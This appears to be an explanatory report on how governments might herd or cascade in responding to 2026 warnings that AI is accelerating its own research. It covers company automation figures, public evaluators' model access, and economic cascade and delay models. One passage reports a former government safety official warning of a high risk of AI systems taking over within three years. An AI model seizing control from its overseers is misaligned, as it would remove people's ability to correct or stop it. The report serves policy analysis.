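# Information cascades and herding in national responses to AI acceleration warnings

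## The warnings, and what each government can check for itself

An information cascade can form when people decide one after another and each can see what the others before them chose. Once a few people have made the same choice, the next person copies it regardless of what she knows herself, and so does everyone after her. A large group can therefore end up on one course because of what the first two or three people happened to believe. Economists use the idea to explain fads. It may also fit governments, since a ministry facing an unfamiliar danger often looks first at what other countries have done.

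In 2026, laboratories, scientists and a British government institute publicly warned that artificial intelligence was speeding up its own development, or soon would. This report calls such public claims acceleration warnings. Most governments have little means of checking them, but all can see how the American and British governments respond.

### What the warnings claim

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in two steps. First, AI systems take over a growing share of AI R&D, which has the effect of adding researchers. Second, this larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. If this loop is strong enough, advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less, which the paper calls an intelligence explosion. A related term, recursive self-improvement, refers to AI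 systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement.

They are mostly concerned with software. A laboratory can use a better model to help develop the next one almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. They estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, at running costs like today's, a single developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the frontier companies currently employ.

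The evidence that the first step is under way comes largely from the companies. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's account, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also said that AI completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. According to the GovAI summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days.

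Governments can also use an outside measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May the best models had reached the limit of what the test could measure, and METR was calling any result above 16 hours unreliable.

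The second step is harder to establish. It depends on whether the extra research effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this balance as a number called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if the number is above one and fades if it is below one. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held after full automation and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Both conditions are far from certain, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and the models stylised.

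### Why the evidence is ambiguous

Most of the reasons for doubt are in the same paper. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, a pattern that a strong feedback loop would be unlikely to produce. They cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, in reporting that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. They add that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

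Computing power may be the most serious obstacle to a software-driven explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and the little data available suggest that such an explosion is impossible if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't yet know whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones with some success. A training run can also take three months or more, however many human or AI researchers there are. And GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

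The companies' figures also don't directly measure what a government wants to know. A firm where AI writes 80% of the code is not necessarily moving five times as fast, because writing code may never have been what limited its speed. The firms compile these figures themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic staff helped write the warning. It isn't clear which way their interests would bias the figures, since a claim of acceleration can impress investors but also invite regulation.

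The risk remains uncertain even to people with inside experience. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In a series of public lectures, speaking for himself, he argued that AI would probably advance much faster within a year or two, and that there was a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. He also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could put a number on that risk, and that someone might say 10%, 50% or 90%. A careful adviser could read all the public material and either agree or disagree with his warning.

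### Who can test the claims

Britain has gone furthest in building a public body to make these checks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models before release and informs the British and allied governments about what the models can do. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Its parent department, DSIT, plans to spend £60 million a year on it until 2029/30.

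AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the laboratories on its own soil but far less money. Washington renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence later in 2026. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to give the centre a legal footing, told a July hearing that it would need closer to $100 million a year. Associated Press (2026) put the centre's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year $10 million loan as CAISI funding, and reports that AISI has almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff.

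CAISI has strong technical staff and still tests models. But Transformer reported that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to it, and that its tests seem to have had little influence when Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In June 2026 the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. CAISI and AISI have an agreement to share research and testing. A government without such an agreement can see how Washington responds to a model but learns little about what CAISI found.

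AISI's weakness is that it cannot demand access to models and depends on voluntary agreements with developers. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, or to anyone else outside the United States. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Then, in late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. That report, relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relies on unnamed sources.

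On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The same month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Still, Narayan conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). The best-funded public evaluator's access to models had changed twice in about six weeks, and the British government had made neither decision.

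The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, said that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth", and he wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. That would fix the access problem for finished models. It would do less for acceleration warnings, because the dispute is over what happens earlier, when companies use their new systems internally. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the relevant data, such as how far AI has automated the research and how spending divides between people, experiments and AI labour, exists only inside those companies. Existing reporting laws and codes either cover this internal use poorly or fail to specify which indicators a company must report. Evaluators can test what a model can do, but the test won't show them how much faster the next model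 is coming. In a November letter to the prime minister, AISI called its view of where AI was heading "highly uncertain", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

A state with no evaluator has only the companies' announcements, public benchmarks, the press, and whatever AISI publishes or an ally shares. Building an evaluator is expensive. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes an enlarged American centre, estimates that it would cost $155–275 million to set up and another $67–155 million a year to run. A smaller country could build something more modest, but it would still have to persuade a foreign laboratory to hand over a model, and Britain's experience in the autumn suggests that a promise to do so may be unreliable.

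Twenty governments that each read Anthropic's figure of 26% share one piece of evidence. If Anthropic measured it badly, they will all be wrong, even though none of them copied another.

### Watching instead of checking

Suppose a fire alarm goes off in an office. Everyone on the floor has a little information. One man half remembers an email about a drill, and a woman near the stairs thinks she smells smoke. Each has a private signal, meaning evidence or an assessment that one decider holds and the others cannot see. The two people nearest the door stay at their desks. They are the early movers, because the others see their decision before making their own, and staying put counts as a decision. The woman reasons that if both chose to stay, they probably smelled nothing, so she trusts their judgment over her own and stays.

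The next man sees three people sitting. He learns nothing from the third, though he may not realise it, because she would have stayed whatever she had smelled. An information cascade starts with her. Each person from then on does what the earlier choices suggest, regardless of their own signal, so the later choices reveal nothing new. Ten more people may have smelled smoke without the others finding out. If the two by the door had got up instead, the same reasoning could have led everyone to leave, even if the smell was only burnt toast.

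Herding is when deciders converge on one action because of what others do, for any reason. A cascade is one kind of herding. A man who stays at his desk because he would feel foolish standing alone in the car park is herding, even if he is fairly sure that there is a fire. People who all run when thick smoke fills the room are not herding, because each is reacting to the smoke.

Governments hold signals that are literally private. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked what the British government knew about AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Other governments can see whether Britain legislates, but not whether test results influenced the decision or what those results were.

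The office is a simplification because its occupants never speak, whereas governments exchange notes and AISI publishes some of its measurements. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced AISI's first public report in December 2025. The more information is shared, the less a government has to infer from its neighbours' behaviour. But a report on models from 2025 is a weak guide to what a laboratory was doing in the autumn of 2026.

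### What a mistake would look like

A government overreacts if it takes a drastic step that all the governments' combined evidence would not have justified, and it underreacts if it fails to act when that evidence would have justified acting. Outcomes are a poor guide to either mistake, because a precaution can be sensible even if the disaster never comes.

For the United States, overreaction might mean legally capping how much more capable models may become within a given period, or ordering data centres to halt automated research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider such limits and to develop ways of pausing particular research workloads, so these measures are not unreasonable in themselves. Using them would be a mistake if the evidence were too weak to justify the harm, which includes delaying medical treatments. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly drafted power could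 let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

Most states host no frontier laboratory, so they have nothing to pause. If they overreacted, they would do so with the powers they have, such as barring hospitals and ministries from using new models or freezing permits for data centres. A bank that could no longer use the latest model to find flaws in its software would be less secure.

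A government that does not act on a warning mostly leaves rules and plans unwritten. It would have no requirement that laboratories report how far they have automated their research, no emergency plan for a loss of control over an AI system, and no channel for telling other states about an incident. Chan and colleagues argue that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that waits for proof may get it too late to use it. Inaction is also harder for other governments to interpret than action, because a ministry that has studied a warning and found it weak looks much the same from abroad as one that has never read it.

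## How copied decisions can hide the evidence

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a mathematical model of the reasoning in the office fire alarm example, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar one the same year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed. The model below is the simplest in that survey, applied to governments deciding whether to restrict AI.

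### Governments deciding in turn

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress is dangerous enough to justify restrictions. Governments decide one at a time whether to restrict it. Each has one private signal, which points to danger or to safety and is right with probability p. The signals err independently. Each government sees every earlier decision, including decisions not to restrict, but not why it was made. Restricting needlessly and failing to restrict when necessary are equally harmful. The action threshold, meaning the probability of danger above which a government judges it better to act, is therefore 50%. A government that finds the evidence exactly balanced follows its own signal.

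Suppose p = 0.7. The first government has only its own signal. If the signal points to danger, the government puts the probability of danger at 70% and restricts AI. If it points to safety, the government puts that probability at 30% and leaves AI alone. Everyone else can therefore work out the signal from the decision.

Suppose the first government restricted. The second now has two signals, one inferred from that decision and one of its own. A danger signal is 7/3 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3. Two danger signals turn even odds into 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5%. If the second government's own signal points to safety, the two signals cancel and the probability returns to 50%. It then follows its own signal and does not restrict, so its decision reveals its signal too.

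If both governments restricted, the third starts from an 84.5% probability of danger. A danger signal of its own would raise that to 92.7%, and a safety signal would lower it only to 70%, which is still above the threshold. It restricts in both cases, so a cascade has begun. The fourth government knows that the third would have restricted whatever its signal, so it learns nothing from that decision and faces the same calculation, as does every later government. The probability based on public evidence stays at 84.5% however many governments join, because all their decisions together provide only as much evidence as two signals.

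If the first two governments disagree, their signals cancel and the third must rely on its own signal, as the first did. More generally, a cascade starts as soon as two more governments have chosen one action than the other.

### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose the danger is real. The first two governments both have correct signals with probability 0.49 and both have mistaken ones with probability 0.09. With probability 0.42 they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. Each pair has the same odds, so the probability that the eventual cascade is on the wrong action is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. If each signal is correct with probability p, the formula is (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The same formula applies when the danger isn't real, but in a wrong cascade the governments then overreact instead of underreacting.

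The 15.5% figure counts a cascade as wrong when it doesn't match the truth. This report instead calls a cascade wrong when the pooled signals favored the other action, which is a fairer test of governments that cannot know the truth. Switching definitions changes the figure by at most 2.6 percentage points, because 21 governments that shared their signals and went with the majority would err about 2.6% of the time.

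Copying does help. A government acting alone at p = 0.7 is wrong 30% of the time, and the cascade roughly halves that. But the cascade is still about six times as likely to be wrong as the majority of 21 signals, because most of the governments' signals never become visible.

| Accuracy of each signal (p) | One government alone errs | The cascade is wrong | Majority of 21 signals errs | Average number of signals used before the cascade |
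| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30.8% | 17.4% | 3.8 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | 2.6% | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 2.9 |

Nobody has measured p for acceleration warnings. The public evidence is ambiguous enough that 0.6 seems more plausible than 0.8, though this is a guess. At 0.6, the cascade is wrong almost a third of the time. Even full sharing among 21 governments would fail in about one case in six, though it would fail less often if each government's own evidence were more reliable.

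Cascades also start early. At p = 0.7, there is a 58% chance that the third government is already in one and an almost 99% chance that the eleventh is. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the order of the first few decisions. Suppose 21 governments face a real danger, and 15 have danger signals while six have safety signals, which is close to the expected split. Together, those signals would put the probability of danger above 99.9%. Yet none of the 21 will restrict if two of the six governments with safety signals decide first, whereas all 21 will if two of the other 15 do.

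### When one government knows more

In the model so far, every government gets an equally good signal. In practice, AISI's tests give Britain better information than most. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a well-informed early mover can lead the others to the wrong answer.

Suppose the first government's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's 70%. A second government with a contrary signal copies the first, because the first signal is slightly stronger than its own, and every later government does the same. The cascade rests on one signal and is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% when all the signals were equally weak. If the better-informed government goes second, the first government's decision stays informative and the error falls to about 17%. Copying an expert first mover produces fewer errors than the ordinary cascade only if the expert is right more than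 84.5% of the time. AISI is probably not that reliable about acceleration, though it may be about a finished model.

The example has also assumed so far that signals are free, but an evaluator is expensive. Suppose the first government has built one and restricted, and the second is deciding whether to pay for its own. A danger signal would confirm that it should restrict. A safety signal would put the probability of danger at exactly 50%, where restricting is as good as not restricting. Neither result would make copying a mistake, so Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that the second government won't pay even a small amount. The third won't either. All of them then depend on the first government's signal, which is wrong 30% of the time. They save money, but their decisions are no more accurate than if each had bought a signal and decided alone.

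This result is somewhat oversimplified, since real evaluators do other useful work and governments want their own evidence to defend their decisions. Still, the incentive is plausible. A finance ministry that sees Britain testing frontier models has a reason to ask what a second evaluator would change.

### Signals strong enough to break a cascade

In the basic model, no government can be more than 70% sure from its own evidence alone. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen asked in 2000 what happens without such a limit. They call signals unbounded if there is always some chance, however small, of receiving one that is arbitrarily close to conclusive. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that in a model with two possible truths and two actions, deciders are certain to settle on the right action eventually if and only if signals are unbounded.

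The reason is that some government will eventually get evidence strong enough to outweigh the others' decisions. Suppose the first two governments did not restrict, and everyone has copied them, so the probability of danger based on public evidence is 15.5%. Then one government obtains a laboratory's internal data, which on its own would have made it 95% sure of danger. Combining the data with the public evidence gives a probability of about 78%, so the government restricts. If others know that only strong evidence could have prompted this, they learn from it and may follow.

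A long run of identical decisions in the historical record is not necessarily a cascade. With unbounded signals, governments may all act alike for years even though each would have acted differently if it had seen strong enough contrary evidence. Each decision still carries a little information, because it shows that the government found no evidence strong enough to make it depart from the others.

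Smith and Sørensen's result is about the long run, but there are fewer than 200 governments. If one government in fifty had evidence of that strength, the chance that any of the first twenty had it would be about a third. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that the average wait for the last wrong decision can be infinite, depending on how rare the strong signals are. They point out that no data could distinguish extremely rare decisive signals from none. For acceleration warnings, a decisive signal would probably require the companies' internal data, which few governments are likely to get.

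### Finer choices and different interests

Governments have options besides restricting AI or leaving it alone, such as funding an evaluator, requiring reports from companies, or restricting only some uses. If the options formed a smooth scale and each government chose the point that matched its beliefs, a government at 84% would act slightly more strictly than one at 70%. Later governments could then recover every signal from the decisions, and no cascade would form.

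A few extra options may not be enough to prevent a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that an attractive middle option sometimes makes cascades start sooner, because deciders choose it before revealing what they know. A voluntary code could have this effect, since a worried government and a relaxed one might both sign it.

Banerjee's 1992 model shows that choices can hide private evidence even when people choose from a continuous scale. Each person picks a point on a line, and only the exact right point brings any reward. Some people have no signal, while others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they don't know which. Because a near miss earns nothing, nobody has a reason to move partway towards their own signal, and a crowd can gather at the wrong point. Most AI policy is probably less demanding, since a rule that is slightly too strict still provides most of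 the intended benefit.

Differences between governments can also help. In Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers's *Social learning with private and common values*, each decider has private preferences as well as a private signal, and under weak conditions the sequence of choices always reveals the truth as the number of deciders grows. Some governments will be undecided enough that their own evidence still determines their choice. But the path to the truth can be complicated, and an observer who doesn't know a government's interests may mistake a decision based on them for one based on evidence. For example, a restriction that protects a domestic company can look from abroad like a response to a worrying test result.

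### Counting copies as evidence

The deciders in these models consider what each earlier decision could have revealed, but a busy official may just count the decisions. If three governments announce that AI is accelerating dangerously, and each has an independent signal with p = 0.7, the probability of danger rises from 50% to about 93%. If all three are repeating one laboratory's report, there is only one signal and the probability is 70%. If two share the report and the third has evidence of its own, it is 84.5%.

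Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, modeled what happens when everyone makes this mistake. Their naive deciders treat each earlier action as if it reflected only that person's private signal, ignoring that the person had also watched others. In the model, each action reveals the decider's exact belief, and signals range from worthless to almost conclusive, so deciders who avoided the mistake would always reach the truth in the end.

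The first two deciders make no mistake. The third counts the first signal twice, once in the first action and again in the second, which already reflects it. The fourth counts it four times, because it appears once in each of the first two actions and twice in the third. The count doubles with each further decider and reaches 256 by the tenth. If the first few signals are misleading, the later ones may never outweigh them.

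In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, about 11% of these naive sequences ended in complete confidence in the wrong answer. At the tenth decision, roughly 11% of naive deciders gave the truth a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of careful ones. *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) fills a gap in the proof that naive deciders always end up certain of some answer, without changing the conclusion.

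Careful deciders can be wrong quite often, but they are rarely both wrong and very confident. Eyster and Rabin show that if the two possibilities start out equally likely, a careful decider has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of the false one. In the simple model with p = 0.7, a careful government that sees ten others restrict should put the probability of danger at 84.5%, while a naive one would put it above 99.9%. Both would restrict, so their behaviour looks the same, but the naive government might restrict much more than the evidence warrants and would need far more contrary evidence to reconsider.

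Small mistakes about how common copying is may be harmless. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2016 model by J. Aislinn Bohren in which some people copy and some act alone. If people are only slightly wrong about the amount of copying, they still reach the truth. If they badly underestimate it, they can become certain of a falsehood, and if they badly overestimate it, they never settle on a belief.

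Eyster and Rabin's naive deciders do not count a public signal again each time someone acts on it, as long as everyone knows that everyone has seen it. This would apply to Anthropic's published figure of 26%, at least if governments say that they are relying on it, but not if a minister cites "our own assessment" when that assessment is a summary of the same figure. When governments share classified briefings, it would be especially hard for outsiders to tell how much of their evidence is independent.

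If 21 governments all base their decisions on one report with p = 0.7, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. The cascade would be wrong only 15.5% of the time, because it uses at least two separate signals.

### What people do in the laboratory

An experimenter can hand out the private signals and so knows when someone has ignored one. In an early test in 1997, the economists Anderson and Holt had six people take turns guessing which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Each person had a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. The model's predictions partly held up. Goeree and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that 64% of the 45 sequences contained a cascade that lasted to the end, and 27% contained one that someone broke. People whose own signal contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which should never happen under the model.

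In a group of only six people, even a short cascade can last to the end. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) therefore used sequences of 20 or 40 people, all students at Caltech or UCLA. A die roll chose between two urns of nine balls, one mostly blue and the other mostly red, and each student privately saw the colour of one ball from the chosen urn. The students then guessed the urn in turn, and every guess appeared on everyone's screen. A correct guess paid $1.00 and an incorrect one $0.10. The majority colour made up five of the nine balls in some sessions and six in others, so the ball a student saw indicated the correct urn about 56% or 67% of the time. These figures come from a 2004 working-paper version and may differ slightly from the published ones.

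The model predicts that nearly every such sequence should end in a permanent cascade. But a cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people, and in 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. Cascades formed in every sequence, but then collapsed and formed again, on average three or more times per sequence. When someone broke a cascade, their own signal had contradicted it 84% of the time. Others could therefore learn from that choice, so learning continued when the model predicts it should have stopped.

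This improved accuracy, though less than the paper's title suggests. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in just over 21% of cases, and in the rest the group returned to the same mistake. Fewer than 6% of the right cascades that broke were followed by a wrong one. Later cascades were therefore right more often than earlier ones, but it might take several collapses to reach a right one.

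Cascades are also less stable when signals are weak. They lasted in 3% of the sequences with the weaker signals and 13% of those with the stronger ones. Goeree and colleagues also ran one session of 20 people with signals that were right three-quarters of the time, and 28 of 30 cascades lasted. A single session is limited evidence, but it suggests that the textbook cascade may be realistic when people have fairly good information. By the formula above, one cascade in ten would be wrong at that accuracy.

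People also tended to copy too little in other experiments. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-study of 13 experimental datasets found, as Eyster and Rabin report, that subjects followed their predecessors far less than they should have, given what following would have earned them. In Agranov, Gillen and Persitz's *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (2026), people guessed repeatedly while watching their neighbours in a network. They reacted too little to new information and imitated better-informed neighbours too little.

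Copying can help even when everyone has the same evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) gave some groups a public set of data and others the same data plus a view of everyone's past choices. The choices contained no extra information about the right answer, but the people who could see them chose correctly more often. One possible explanation is that some people misread the data and did better by imitating those who had read it well. This may be the strongest argument for a ministry with a small staff and a long technical report to watch what other countries do.

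People can copy too little on average and still double count in the way Eyster and Rabin describe, by giving too little weight to the crowd as a whole but far too much to its first few members. Eyster and Rabin report that in a 2004 study by Dorothea Kübler and Weizsäcker, more subjects behaved like naive counters than like any other type. A year later, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that longer cascades were more stable, which is consistent with people treating each extra copy as new evidence.

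Experienced professionals can follow a crowd into error. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed the incorrect actions of others instead of their own signals.

### From students to ministries

There are about as many governments as there were students in one of these sequences, but each student played 20 or 30 rounds and learned the correct urn after each one. A government decides how to respond to a new kind of danger perhaps once, and may not find out for years whether it was right. The slow correction in the long experiments depended on people repeatedly breaking cascades, and a group of 20 governments would have few chances to do so.

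Deliberation could make this better or worse. Some of the students who broke a cascade were probably careless or stubborn, and their choices kept information reaching everyone who chose after them. A cabinet that spends months on a decision, with officials checking the reasoning, may break from a cascade less often. It would then be closer to the model's careful decider, and a mistaken cascade among such governments would last longer than one among students. But long deliberation also produces hearings, consultations and published advice, which others can read to learn the reasons for a decision. The students could not do this. The value of that record depends on how candid it is, and the most important reasons here may involve secret test results.

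The finding that people copy too little may carry over to governments that trust their own experts more than foreign ones. It is less reassuring for governments without their own experts. The students all had signals of equal quality and knew it, but many ministries have almost no private signal about AI acceleration and can only guess how good anyone else's is. Copying may be the sensible choice for them, even though it gives the next government no new evidence.

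The students' signals were also independent, since each student drew her own ball, whereas much of what governments know about AI acceleration comes from the same few companies.

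## How governments waiting for one another end in shared inaction

In the sequential model with even odds, a cascade of inaction starts only after early governments have seen reassuring evidence and decided against restrictions. But governments can also all fail to act when none of them has dismissed the danger. If the danger seems unlikely to begin with, each may have alarming evidence that isn't strong enough on its own to act on. And if governments can choose when to decide, each may wait to see what the others do.

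### What it takes to act

A government that restricts AI suffers a loss, C, if the danger turns out not to be real. If the danger is real and the government fails to act, its loss is L, the harm that restrictions would have prevented minus the losses they would have caused. If the probability of danger is P, the expected loss is P × L from doing nothing and (1 − P) × C from acting. Acting is better when P is above C/(C + L), the action threshold.

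L, the loss a government can prevent by acting, can be much smaller than the catastrophe itself. A country with no frontier laboratory might believe that runaway AI progress would be disastrous but that its own restrictions would barely reduce the risk. Its threshold for acting would then be high, and other governments could learn little from its inaction about how worried it was.

Suppose the probability of danger starts at 20% instead of 50%, and each government again has one signal that is right 70% of the time. An alarming signal raises the probability to 37%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 9.7%. Whether either signal changes a government's decision depends on how the harm from acting needlessly compares with the harm from failing to act when the danger is real.

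| Loss from failing to act | Action threshold | Government with an alarming signal (37%) | Government with a reassuring signal (9.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L = C | 50% | Does not act | Does not act |
| L = 4C | 20% | Acts | Does not act |
| L = 10C | 9.1% | Acts | Acts |

If acting on a false danger is as bad as ignoring a real one, the first government does nothing whatever its signal. The second therefore learns nothing from the first and is in the same position, as is every later government. They all fail to act without copying one another. Yet two alarming signals together would put the probability that the danger is real at 58%, enough to justify action. If the danger is real and there are 21 governments, about 15 should have alarming signals, and pooling all 21 signals would then put the probability above 99%. Without sharing, the governments miss every real danger. If they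 shared their signals, they would act on a real danger about 93% of the time and on a false one less than 1% of the time.

When L is four times C, the threshold equals the starting probability, so either signal can tip the decision. The first governments therefore follow their own signals, and the cascades that form later are wrong 15.5% of the time, the same rate as when the starting odds are even. Because the danger is real in only one case in five, everyone acts needlessly in 12.4% of all cases and everyone fails to act on a real danger in 3.1%. That balance is reasonable if failing to act on a real danger is four times as bad as acting needlessly.

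When L is ten times C, every government restricts AI, even one with a reassuring signal, because the probability is then 9.7%, still above the threshold. Again, no government reveals its signal. Two reassuring signals together would have lowered the probability to 4.4%, making restriction a mistake.

In this example, signals affect decisions only if L is between about 1.7 and 9.3 times C. Estimates of L could easily differ by more than that when the worst case is losing control of AI systems. Beliefs about costs can therefore determine which herd forms before anyone looks at the evidence. An industry could bring about shared inaction without disputing the danger, by convincing governments that restrictions would be ruinous. A campaign could have the opposite effect by convincing them that the loss would be unlimited.

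Differences in costs can break the deadlock. Suppose 20 governments have equal costs, and everyone knows that the remaining one has L = 4C. If that government goes first and restricts AI, the others can infer that its signal was alarming, which raises the probability from 20% to 37%. If the next government also has an alarming signal, it puts the probability at 58% and acts. But if it has a reassuring signal and doesn't act, the probability returns to 20% and none of the rest will act.

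The threshold also depends on the measure. Requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research is much less disruptive than halting that research, so a government might sensibly require reports at a probability of 10% but still refuse to order a halt at 40%.

### Waiting to see who moves

The discussion so far has assumed that governments decide in a fixed order. In practice they can usually choose when to decide, and many would prefer someone else to go first. *Delays* (2010), a chapter in Christophe Chamley's textbook on herding, describes the shaky American recovery of 1993, when firms looked for good news in what other firms were doing. Chamley writes that "everyone could be waiting because everyone is waiting".

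The book *Rational Herds* describes a hot room where everyone wants the window open but nobody wants to get up to open it. Governments may wait for a similar reason, since American restrictions on American laboratories could protect other countries too. But people may also wait when all they gain from someone else's action is information.

Chamley and Douglas Gale modelled this kind of waiting in 1994, and Ohio State University's lecture notes *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* work through the model. In their model, some firms find a risky investment opportunity, and finding one is a sign that conditions are good. Each of these firms can invest at once or wait to see how many others do. Investments are irreversible, and delay reduces the profit. If firms are pessimistic enough, none invests, and if they are optimistic enough, all invest immediately. In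 between, each invests with a probability that makes investing and waiting equally attractive.

*Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2012) includes a game with the same logic. Recast as a policy choice between two governments, the game starts with even odds of danger and gives each government one signal that is right 70% of the time. C is 6.5 and L is 3.5, so the action threshold is 65%. A government with an alarming signal puts the probability of danger at 70% and expects to gain 0.5 by acting immediately. Waiting one round reduces any gain by a tenth.

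Suppose the other government always acts immediately on an alarming signal. There is a 58% chance that it has one. If it does, the waiting government sees it act, raises its own estimate to 84.5% and follows, for an expected gain of 1.95. If the other government does nothing, the waiting government also stays out and avoids a probable mistake. Waiting is then worth about 1.02, twice as much as acting immediately.

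But the other government can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns anything. In equilibrium, a government with an alarming signal acts immediately 49% of the time. Waiting is then worth exactly 0.5, the same as acting, so on average the governments do no better than if they couldn't see each other. According to the lecture notes, strategic delay also uses up all the gains from learning in Chamley and Gale's model.

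If neither government acts in the first round, each takes the other's silence as mild reassurance. A government with an alarming signal then lowers its estimate of the probability of danger to 64%, just below the threshold for acting, and never acts. When both governments have alarming signals, neither ever acts about a quarter of the time, even though the probability of danger given both signals is 84.5%.

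The problem is worse with ten governments, because each can learn more by waiting. In equilibrium, only 7% of those with alarming signals act immediately. Even if the danger is real, there is about a 60% chance that nobody acts in the first round, in which case nobody ever does. If the ten had pooled their signals, they would have acted 85% of the time.

Nica (2011) explains in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* that investment in Chamley and Gale's model also ends after any period in which no firm invests. When there are very many firms, hardly any invest at first, and then investment either surges or collapses. If delay costs almost nothing, firms almost never invest by mistake, but investment can still collapse when it would have been profitable. A period without action would be less final for governments, because new evidence about AI arrives from outside, which does not happen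 in the model.

Waiting also becomes less attractive when action is clearly worthwhile. If the values are swapped, so that C is 3.5 and L is 6.5, both governments in the pair act immediately on an alarming signal. In a group of ten, 75% of those with alarming signals do the same. A bias towards inaction isn't inevitable either. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Chamley in which everyone can act and has a direct signal. It has several equilibria and no general bias towards investing too little. If people expect others to move only when they are very confident, each move reveals a lot, so waiting is more worthwhile. Different expectations could produce an early rush.

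In Ivanov and colleagues' laboratory game, the size of the group made almost no difference to how many people waited. Among players with favourable signals, 39% acted immediately in groups of ten and 38% in groups of two, but the predicted shares were 7% and 49%. Players seem not to have noticed how much more they could learn in the larger group. Some also acted after a round in which nobody else had, which should never happen in equilibrium.

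Players were also slow to follow. In the ten-player game, everyone with a favourable signal should act after seeing three others do so, but players did so in only 36% of 42 decisions. If governments behave similarly, total paralysis in a large group is less likely than in theory, but few others may join a government that risks moving first.

### Long calm and sudden action

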